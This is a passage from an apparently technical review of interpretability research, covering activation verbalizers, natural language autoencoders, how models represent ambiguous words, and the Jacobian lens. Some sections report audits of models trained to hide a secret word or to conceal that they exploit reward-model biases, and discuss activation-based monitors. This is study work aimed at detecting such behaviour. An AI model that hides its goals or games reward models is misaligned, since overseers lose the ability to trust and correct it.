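With Llama 3, the tuned verbalizer did better than the text-only model on questions about athletes and worse on questions about which countries foods come from. Their equal averages show that a high score requires nothing from the target model beyond its input, but not that the verbalizer ignored the activations, because it needed them to identify the country or athlete in question. Patchscopes' average was also unstable, rising from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same tests in a different order.

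The wording of the question can also affect the second model's answer. When the question about the New Zealand coin included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the tuned verbalizer agreed, but it rejected a more tentative suggestion that the currency was the forint. Small changes in wording lowered accuracy somewhat even without such a hint. Bauer and colleagues found a different bias in oracles based on Qwen, a family of open models, which often answered "no" to yes/no questions regardless of the activations. When the task was to judge whether a model was flattering the user, this bias limited one oracle's accuracy to 50%, although the relative strength of its "yes" and "no" still separated flattering from non-flattering cases well.

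### Turning activations back into text

Like an ideal probe, a verbalizer could recover the input text from the activations and then use that text to work out its answers. To see how far this could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reproduce input texts from activations at layer 15. Given the activations of all tokens, it recovered the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap. From a single activation, it usually recovered the structure but got the details wrong. For instance, it reproduced a team's 2005 move to Pizza Hut Park as a 2005 move to the Emirates Stadium.

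They then gave the recovered texts to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which received no activations.

| Question | Tuned verbalizer | Answer from recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 |

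Answers based only on the recovered text matched or beat the tuned verbalizer's on four of the six kinds of question. With texts recovered from a single activation, the best version matched or beat Patchscopes on three. Recovering the text would be enough to explain most of the verbalizers' scores, though these results don't establish that verbalizers do this internally.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* describes a method in which one model converts an activation into text and a second answers questions from that text alone. This makes it easier to see where an answer came from. But the method aims to recover what the input says, so it would reveal the studied model's interpretation only if that interpretation happened to distort the recovered text.

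### Facts that only the target has learned

A test of privileged information needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target on 500 short biographies and interviews about each person. The target then processed only the words "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer had to supply the rest. In the first version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit the stereotype suggested by the name. The second version shuffles them, and the third uses invented names and attributes. The accuracies for country with Llama 3 were:

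| Version | Example | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the invented people, both methods scored zero for all six attributes, although the target could recall between 50% and 92% of them when prompted directly. When the tuned verbalizer described a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers about country matched the original stereotypes 94% of the time. It had apparently obtained the name from the activations and inferred the country from its own associations with that name.

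Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on a larger set of invented people and applied it to an ordinary Llama 3 that had never encountered them. A faithful description should have scored zero. The tuned verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes counts as correct if any of its 32 attempts contains the answer. Whether or not they were guesses, these answers must have come from the verbalizer.

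The zeros are harder to interpret than these positive scores. A model may be able to recall a person's favourite food in one sentence without representing it every time it processes the person's name. In a version with 200 invented people, linear probes trained on activations at the last token scored only 0.18 to 0.38, though they chose among at most ten values. If the activations barely contain the information, a perfect verbalizer would fail too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used relatively small models, with 8 billion parameters, and mostly question-answering tasks.

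### Evidence of access to the target

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test by training the oracle on activations from the original model and applying it to a copy fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people. The oracle therefore had no access to those facts during training. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. This is low, but the fine-tuned model was itself inconsistent on the facts. It answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

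They also tested models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the input, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) made the test stricter by running identical text through three copies of one model, each trained on a different secret word. The same verbalizer gave three different answers. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, neither can explain why the answers differed.

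In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the activations of a Taboo model and the original model. Their verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Subtraction should remove much of what the two models represent alike, including a good part of the text's content.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such secrets matter because only privileged information can give a monitor with access to activations an advantage over one that reads just the transcript. But the model has learned to hint at the secret word, which need not be part of how it interprets the user's message. These experiments therefore show that verbalizers can obtain privileged information, but not that they can report the model's interpretation.

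*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested attributes that a text only implies, such as the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself, and this was true for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question tested. So the descriptions conveyed information that the model failed to report when asked directly. A skilled linguist might still find the same evidence in the text, which would make it part of what the text says. The verbalizer, rather than Qwen3-8B, may also have inferred the writer's native language from traces of unusual grammar in the activations.

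### Confabulation in autoencoders

Li and colleagues didn't test autoencoders, but their complaint about benchmarks applies to them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all of their quantitative evaluations. They use these evaluations to compare autoencoders with one another and to show that descriptions become more informative during training.

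They also report that descriptions contain many false statements about the input, and that training doesn't reduce the rate. Given a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a specific source that the text never mentions. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract individual claims from descriptions and check them against the text. Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about names or details, and most false claims were at least related to the topic. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

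These checks compare descriptions with the text, so a correct report of a model's misreading would count as a confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their findings to claims about the input. Repetition doesn't show that an interpretation comes from the model rather than the verbalizer, because a verbalizer with a fixed assumption would repeat it at every token.

In one of their cases, the descriptions did depart from the text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the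 original language, and later found such examples. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. But they could equally have reflected the Russian reply the model was about to give, and the faulty examples fit both explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested causal influence by editing a description and converting the edit into a steering vector. When a model had planned to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to suggest "mouse", and about half the time the model changed its rhyme to match. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because adding a "mouse" direction might change the rhyme whatever the verbalizer had written.

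The verbalizer's own knowledge may have affected one of the audits. The audited model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases and hide this. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although its training texts didn't mention it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so information about the study was already in its weights. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations did contribute something. A useful control would be to apply the same verbalizer to activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its descriptions still named the study, the information would be coming from the verbalizer.

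### Changing the initial summaries

An independent robustness study tested how much an autoencoder's descriptions depend on the summaries used to start its training. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and changed the instructions they gave Claude for writing the summaries.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of that stage. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. So training removes material that doesn't help the reconstructor, even when it is mixed into the rest of the text.

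Next, Claude wrote false statements related to each passage. An autoencoder that started from these statements reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of one that started from normal summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the autoencoders' descriptions with the texts. It judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims to be true, and 7.6% of the second's, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well from descriptions that are almost entirely false.

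This may be partly because Claude had usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when it invented the rest. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims could also have helped if they varied consistently with the topic. The experiment used one small, older model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so the percentages may not apply to larger autoencoders. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true.

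### Two models that read one text differently

A description may draw on the input text, the target model's interpretation of it, and the assumptions of the verbalizer, the second model that writes the description. In most experiments, all three would produce the same description. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using information from them. To isolate the target's interpretation, the experiment also needs two targets that interpret the same text differently.

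The restaurant review "Not once in six visits did the staff fail to greet us" could serve as an example. Suppose that model A takes it as praise and model B, a fine-tuned copy of A, takes it as a complaint. The researcher confirms this by asking each model whether the staff greeted the guest. The researcher then trains one verbalizer starting from A and another starting from B, and gives each verbalizer the activations of both models on the review. The prediction depends on where the description comes from:

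| Source of the description | A's activations, verbalizer from A | A's activations, verbalizer from B | B's activations, verbalizer from A | B's activations, verbalizer from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input text | Praise | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| Target's construal | Praise | Praise | Complaint | Complaint |
| Verbalizer's assumptions | Praise | Complaint | Praise | Complaint |

An auditor who initializes a verbalizer from the model under study gets only the first and last of these combinations, in which the target's interpretation and the verbalizer's assumptions predict the same description. Only the two middle combinations, where the predictions differ, can show which of the two the description reflects.

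The models must be closely related for this to work. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama 3's activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of fact fell to between 0 and 0.20. Verbalizers seem to transfer to fine-tuned copies of their original target, as the Taboo experiments show. But fine-tuning can leave traces in the activations on any text, and a verbalizer might detect those instead of how the model read this review. Ordinary conversations made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, which reduces that risk. The researcher should also include plainly worded praise that A and B both read correctly. If the verbalizer returns "complaint" for B's activations on those reviews too, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the misreading.

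## When the words allow two readings, which one does the model represent?

In "Meet me by the bank", "bank" could mean a riverside or a building, and a reader can't tell which without more context. Sentences like this can test whether activations represent the model's interpretation, because the text is the same on both readings. Unlike the misreading test, this test doesn't require the model to make a mistake. If the activations on "bank" represent the riverside more strongly than the building, the model has gone beyond what the text establishes.

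A model's representations can show how it interprets a word or sentence only while the text leaves the meaning open. If an earlier sentence mentions kayaks, the river sense of "bank" becomes part of what the text says. Most experiments on word senses compare two contexts that settle the meaning, so they can show that a model distinguishes the senses of a word, but not how it interprets the word when the context allows both.

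### Word senses

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through the layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. They began with 190 pairs of sentences for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bear", and 97 pairs for words like "mouse", whose newer meaning grew out of an older one. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's activations in the two sentences:

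*d* = 1 − (*h*(A) · *h*(B)) / (‖*h*(A)‖ ‖*h*(B)‖)

A distance of 0 means the two activations point the same way. The researchers also converted each activation into a prediction of the next token and measured how far the two predictions diverged. The activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged, while the predictions diverged most at the end of the network. Swapping late activations between the two sentences still swapped the predictions. A readout based on similarity in late layers would therefore understate how well the model separates the senses.

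The researchers kept only pairs whose predictions already differed by a set amount, so some divergence was guaranteed. In some of the example sentences, the clue also comes after the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the activation on "bank" cannot reflect the river because the attention mask blocks attention to later words. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank", so swapping the activation on that word would change nothing. The swapping result must depend on pairs with an earlier clue, or on swaps at a later token.

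There is some evidence that models use these distinctions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested whether GPT-2 favoured words such as "loan" or words such as "river" according to the sense of "bank" in context. Ablating neurons that responded selectively to one sense lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that didn't distinguish the senses lowered it by less than 1. The 8-point drop is still small, which suggests that the selective neurons carry only part of the distinction.

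A word can also be general without being ambiguous. "Fruit" covers apples and pears, but it doesn't have a separate meaning for each. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words to compare ambiguous and general terms. Adding a synonym that settled an ambiguous word's meaning shifted that word's activations, especially in the middle layers, but general terms stayed unspecific even when the researchers added a narrower term. The paper tentatively suggests that models have to resolve ambiguity but don't have to make a general term more specific.

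### Two parses at once

A garden-path sentence first suggests one grammatical reading but turns out to require another. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) cut such sentences off while both readings were still possible, just before the point that settles which is correct.

| Fragment | Garden-path reading | Other reading |
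|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | He signed the bill. Next token: a comma | The bill starts a new clause. Next token: "was" |
| The guitarist knew the song | He knew the song. Next token: a full stop | He knew something about the song. Next token: "was" |

They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, a very small model, and had 24 fragments of each type. Using sparse autoencoders, they looked for the features with the largest effect on

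*m* = *p*(garden-path token) − *p*("was")

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token. This yielded 65 features for the "signed" type and 155 for the "knew" type. Most of them detected single words in the early layers. In the later layers, many tracked grammar. One was active at the ends of subordinate clauses, another on the objects of verbs, and another on the subjects of clauses such as "the song was too long".

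To check that the model used these features, Hanna and Mueller changed them. In the "signed" fragments, they switched the subject detectors on and the object detectors off at the final noun, and moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun to the verb. The model's preference changed from the comma to "was". A comparable edit in the "knew" fragments made the model prefer the full stop, and editing the same number of random features had no effect. The features don't fully explain the behaviour, though. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce the whole model's preference, they scored 3.48 for "signed" and 0.20 for "knew".

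Features for both readings were active on the ambiguous fragments, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. These averages alone don't show that both readings were active in the same sentence. But on average more than half of the features for each reading were active, and the two shares couldn't add up to more than 100% if every sentence activated features for only one reading. So Hanna and Mueller seem right that the model represents both readings at once, at least some of the time. Probes trained on parsed sentences also gave both grammatical relations a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly, although they favoured "signed the bill" in one type of sentence and a new clause in the other.

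The fragment allows both parses, so keeping both active is faithful to the content. Only the unequal weights go beyond it. However, the researchers selected the features for their effect on the next token. A feature that raises the probability of "was" may represent the coming output as much as a parse, and this experiment can't fully separate the two.

A model's low surprise at "was" in these sentences is weak evidence that it held both readings. People slow down sharply at the word, while language models are much less surprised by it than human reading times would suggest, perhaps because they have kept the second parse available. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested this explanation with models that build explicit parses, which let the researchers limit how many a model held at once. Fewer parses did produce larger effects, but these remained orders of magnitude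 smaller than human ones, even when the researchers removed every parse consistent with the correct reading.

The answer can also depend on the method. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between a sparse autoencoder's codes for different words changed sharply from one kind of sentence to the other. A second method splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new, and the similarities between the predicted parts hardly changed. A researcher could conclude from the first result that the model treats the two kinds of sentence very differently, and from the second that it doesn't.

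### After the sentence resolves

"The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that someone fed the boy chicken and he smiled. After reading it, people often still say that the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma 2 2B questions of this kind. It answered 83.3% correctly for the "knew" type and 70.9% for the "signed" type, where guessing would give 50%.

If the model had used its earlier parses to answer, the features that mattered for the fragments should also have mattered for the answers, but the overlap was 0% for "knew" and 0.2% for "signed". Switching the subject and object detectors on or off also had little effect on the answers. The most influential features simply favoured "yes" or "no", and some of those that favoured "yes" were active on phrases such as "Certainly". The researchers also found no sign that the model had built a new parse.

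The selected features are incomplete, so the true overlap could be larger. Still, the editing result also suggests that the overlap is small. Gemma relied on features for a parse when it predicted how the sentence would continue, but mostly on something else when it answered a question about who did what. This matters for what counts as the model's construal, because a readout of the parse at "bill" would describe what the model used to predict the continuation and reveal little about what it used to answer the question.

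### Words that take a meaning from the context

The possible readings of garden-path sentences come from ordinary English, but other experiments give familiar words a new role. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They made a list of words by moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one, then gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B without mentioning the grid. The model had to predict a word that could come next.

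They measured how well the activations fit the grid with the Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) ‖*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)‖²

Here *h*(*i*) is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the list grew, and the grid became visible when the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. When they used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

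They then put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual weekly circle stayed in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model still followed the new order in its predictions. Someone who looked only at the two strongest directions would have found the ordinary meaning of the weekdays and missed the order the task required.

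It is doubtful that the grid counts as a new meaning. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes that the model only repeats word pairs from earlier in the text. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the model can safely predict "bird" after "apple" again, because consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid. This mechanism uses attention heads, the separate units of an attention block. Some heads copy information from the previous token, and others find what followed the current word earlier. In a reproduction of the task, accuracy was about 0.90. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30, and removing the 32 strongest heads of the other kind lowered it to about 0.40. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85.

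Copying from the previous token may also produce the grid. To show this, the researchers gave each word a random vector *e*(*i*) and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

*e*′(*i*) = *e*(*i*) + average of *e*(*j*) over the neighbours *j* of *i*

A plot of the new vectors showed a clear grid. On this account, the activation on "apple" contains traces of earlier words, and the meaning of "apple" doesn't have to change. The explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the list but the grid appears late. Real heads also transform what they copy.

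Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use the grid for anything else. They call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded but doesn't affect the response. Four open models usually continued the walk correctly when it appeared at the start of their own reply. When the same walk appeared in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens before the answer, they did poorly, although the grid was at least as clear in their activations. In another task, a few examples illustrated a rule such as "move two squares down", and the model had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the smallest grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

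Context can have a stronger effect when it states the arrangement outright. In *Context Is King* (2026), a rule in the prompt determined whether a set of concepts formed a cycle or a branching tree. The activations took that shape even when the rule conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and interventions showed that the model used the shape. This result was clean only in larger models. So the grids may have been inert because it is hard to infer a structure from a long list, and they don't show that models generally fail to use meanings set by context.

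Ordinary phrases also move a word's representation. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studied 23 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. For about 1,000 words, they compared a neutral phrase, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*", with five others that asked about *w*'s category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general facts. The displacement of a word is

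φ(*w*, τ) = *r*(*w*, τ) − *r*(*w*, τ₀)

where *r* is its activation, τ the phrase and τ₀ the neutral one. If a phrase moved every word in the same way, one direction would account for nearly all the variation. The leading direction accounted for only 7% to 15%. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words varied less in direction (−0.21 to −0.41). The pattern of displacements in one model also predicted those of unseen words in three others better than chance.

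These correlations are modest, and none of the phrases changes which sense of a word is meant. "Lemon" refers to the same fruit whether the phrase concerns its taste or the feelings it evokes. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model retrieves one fixed vector for a word and doesn't adjust it to the context.

### The argument from contextuality

A much stronger claim appears in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026). It holds that no fixed assignment of meanings to internal states can reproduce how models interpret ambiguous words. The argument runs as follows:

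1. If internal states had fixed meanings, each ambiguous word would have a definite reading before anyone asked about it.
2. If such readings existed, a quantity called *S* would have to lie between −2 and 2.
3. Models' answers often give values outside that range.
4. So the readings didn't exist beforehand, and fixed meanings for internal states can't account for the answers.

*S* comes from physics, where Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt (hence "CHSH") devised it to test whether particles have definite properties before measurement. Here, the measurements are interpretations of two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", in one sentence. Each answer counts as +1 for one meaning and −1 for the other. *A* and *A*′ are two settings for the first measurement, and *B* and *B*′ two for the second. In this experiment, a setting is a persona, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver. *E*(*A*,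 *B*) is the average product of the two answers, so it is 1 if they always have the same sign and −1 if they never do. Then

*S* = *E*(*A*, *B*) − *E*(*A*, *B*′) + *E*(*A*′, *B*) + *E*(*A*′, *B*′)

Suppose the answers *a*, *a*′, *b* and *b*′ are all fixed in advance. In any single case, the sum is *a*(*b* − *b*′) + *a*′(*b* + *b*′). Since *b* and *b*′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average cannot exceed 2.

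The table below compares a fixed assignment with two cases that break the bound. The ChatGPT figures come from *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), which tested the model 81 times on paired choices for the phrase "The Animal Acts". *B* and *B*′ are swapped to match the formula.

| | Fixed: *a* = *a*′ = *b* = 1, *b*′ = −1 | ChatGPT | A rule that depends on both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
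| *E*(*A*, *B*) | 1 | 0.679 | 1 |
| *E*(*A*, *B*′) | −1 | −0.852 | −1 |
| *E*(*A*′, *B*) | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| *E*(*A*′, *B*′) | −1 | 0.556 | 1 |
| *S* | 2 | 3.09 | 4 |

The rule in the last column is "give opposite answers for *A* with *B*′, and matching answers otherwise". A few lines of ordinary code could implement this rule, and every variable in that code would have a fixed meaning. The rule breaks the bound because the answer to one question depends on the setting of the other, which the derivation rules out. Physicists take great care to prevent such influence. In the ChatGPT test, the model made both choices together, so nothing prevented one from influencing the other, and the result of 3.09 may show only that the model took the whole question into account.

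Agostino and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving each of the four settings to a separate instance of a model, with no shared state. They ran about 32,700 trials on 32 models, ten for each combination of sampling parameters. Of the 1,621 usable combinations, 577 (35.6%) had |*S*| above 2.

But separating the instances creates a different problem, because the true value of *S* can't exceed the bound when the instances are independent. If each instance gives one answer per trial and the same four answers enter all four products, *S* can't exceed 2, by the arithmetic above. If each product uses fresh answers, *S* can exceed 2 by chance. In the long run, though, *E*(*A*, *B*) is the average answer under *A* times the average answer under *B*, so the true value stays within the bound.

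Chance could account for many of these violations. Suppose that the instances under *A*, *A*′ and *B* always answer +1, while the instance under *B*′ answers +1 half the time. The true value of *S* is then 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. With ten fresh answers for each product, the estimates of *S* would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and about 41% of them would exceed 2. The reported values also cluster near 2 for every model, with standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.64. This doesn't prove that the violations are noise. Chance of this kind would almost never produce the highest reported value, 4.0, which would need another explanation, such as a hidden dependence between the answers. Running simulated answers with fixed readings through the same analysis would show how many violations the procedure produces by itself.

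Even if the answers violated the bound, that wouldn't support the conclusion about activations. The persona comes before the ambiguous word, so the activations on "bank" can differ between the surgeon and the bus driver. A direction might stand for "financial institution" in both cases and have a higher value in one. The bound concerns how a word is read across settings, but the conclusion concerns what an activation pattern means, which can stay the same when the word's reading changes. The study measured no activations. Its answers also depended on random sampling, so a model could give the river reading a 40% weight every time and still answer "river" on some runs and "building" on others.

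### One reading, several, or none until asked

In the same study, reversing the order of the two words often changed the probability of a reading by more than 0.5, and under any given set of conditions the answers tended to be decisive. Models that have to give a reading usually settle on one, even if a trivial change would have led them to the other. Hanna and Mueller's models, which only had to continue a fragment, kept features for both parses active. Both results would make sense if models commit to one reading when a task requires it, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of ambiguity, and neither traced a sentence from the activations to the answer.

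To separate these possibilities, a researcher could give the model a sentence such as "Meet me by the bank", measure how strongly the activations favour each sense at the last token, and only then ask, over many runs, what "bank" means. If the model already represents only one sense, the measurement should strongly favour that sense and nearly all the answers should agree with it. If it represents both, their relative strength should predict how often each answer occurs. If the reading forms only in response to the question, the measurement at "bank" should predict very little, but one taken after the question should predict the answers well.

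The evidence so far best supports the view that models hold several readings at once, with unequal weights, at least while a sentence's grammar is unresolved. When earlier words settle a word's sense, models represent that sense and use it. There is less evidence that a reading forms only when a task requires it. Gemma answered questions without returning to its earlier parses, which fits this idea, but an incomplete list of features could give the same impression.

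## Is there a stage at which a model has read the text but not yet interpreted it?

It seems natural to think that a model's early layers represent what a text says and its later layers interpret it. If that were right, a researcher could find the content in an early layer and the interpretation in a later one.

The network's design gives the idea some support. When a layer brings in information from earlier positions, it can use only the activations that enter that same layer. Layer 5 at the end of a message can therefore use what the first few layers computed from the earlier words, but not what layer 50 computed. A judgement that forms only in the late layers can't reach the early ones until the model has written it out as a word, which then enters the first layer as input.

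But the first layer holds little more than separate tokens, and a model has to combine words with one another and with their context even to recognize that "Great, another delay" is a complaint. So the proposal works only if there is a layer where the model has worked out the content but has not yet classified or assessed it.

### Toxicity in the input and the output

Some of the experiments described above are consistent with interpretation building up gradually across layers. Scott and colleagues found that the senses of ambiguous words were furthest apart in the middle layers, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the dose of Tylenol affected the "terrified" vector mainly in later layers. Neither result shows a layer that represents the text's content without an assessment of it.

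Toxic language allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can score both the text a model reads and the text it writes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a probe trained on the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, for 561,808 comments labeled for toxicity. The researchers then used the probe's direction to find weights that make the model more likely to produce toxic words. Because the same direction helped both to classify other people's comments and to find what drives the model's own toxic output, a high value on it could reflect toxicity in the text the model has read or the model's tendency to write toxic text.

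*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) relates the internal representations of more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models separately to the toxicity of the input and of the output that follows. The models strongly encode both, particularly in the lower layers, which doesn't fit a simple sequence in which a model represents the input first and its response later. But toxic prompts tend to lead to toxic continuations, so a probe on a low layer may predict the output's toxicity just by detecting insults in the input. A stricter test would use prompts that are equally toxic but lead to outputs that differ in toxicity.

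### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for stages in a model's processing with the Jacobian lens, which they introduce in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to output it, so it needs no labels, unlike a probe.

Suppose that a researcher makes a small change to the activation at layer *l* and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations at that position and every later one. For a small enough change, a matrix of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes the effect. The lens averages these matrices:

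*J*(*l*) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

The average E runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's original training text. The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it. To read an activation *h*, the researcher computes

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*(U) · norm(*J*(*l*) *h*))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before it predicts, *W*(U) is the fixed matrix that gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The researcher then looks at the tokens with the largest shares. For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one forward pass and one backward pass per output dimension, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), but a researcher has to fit it only once per model.

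The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes two things: the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, and the use that the model is making of it in that prompt. A toy model can show the difference. It knows three words, "great", "angry" and "sorry", and its activations consist of three numbers. In the final layer, these numbers are simply the scores of the three words in that order. (The example leaves out the rescaling and the later positions.)

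After "Great, another delay", a middle layer has the activation *h* = (2, 1, 0). At this depth, the first number stands for anger and the second for the word "great". In a customer-service chat, raising the first number by 1 raises the score of "angry" by 1 and that of "sorry" by 2, because the model apologises to angry customers. In a novel, it raises "angry" by 3 and has no effect on "sorry". In both contexts, the second number raises "great" by 1 and the third raises "sorry" by 1. Averaging the two contexts gives this matrix:

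| Word | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| angry | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| sorry | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying it by *h* gives "angry" a score of 2 × 2 = 4, "sorry" 1 × 2 = 2 and "great" 1 × 1 = 1. The next table compares this method with other ways of reading the same activation, with the softmax shares in brackets.

| Matrix | great | angry | sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
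| None (the logit lens) | 2 (0.67) | 1 (0.24) | 0 (0.09) |
| Customer-service chat only | 1 (0.04) | 2 (0.11) | 4 (0.84) |
| Novel only | 1 (0.01) | 6 (0.99) | 0 (0.00) |
| Average (the J-lens) | 1 (0.04) | 4 (0.84) | 2 (0.11) |

The Jacobian for the chat alone returns the coming apology, while the average Jacobian returns "angry". The logit lens, an older method, treats the middle layer's numbers as final scores, which amounts to setting *J* to the identity matrix. It returns "great" because it reads the number for anger as the score for "great". In real models, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge earlier. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens useful, though less reliable in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites work showing that it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

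Another alternative, the tuned lens, learns a map for each layer that reproduces the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps. The J-lens isn't trained to match the final predictions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why it still works, by connecting the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout. The two differ to the extent that the network is nonlinear and its activations depart from a normal distribution.

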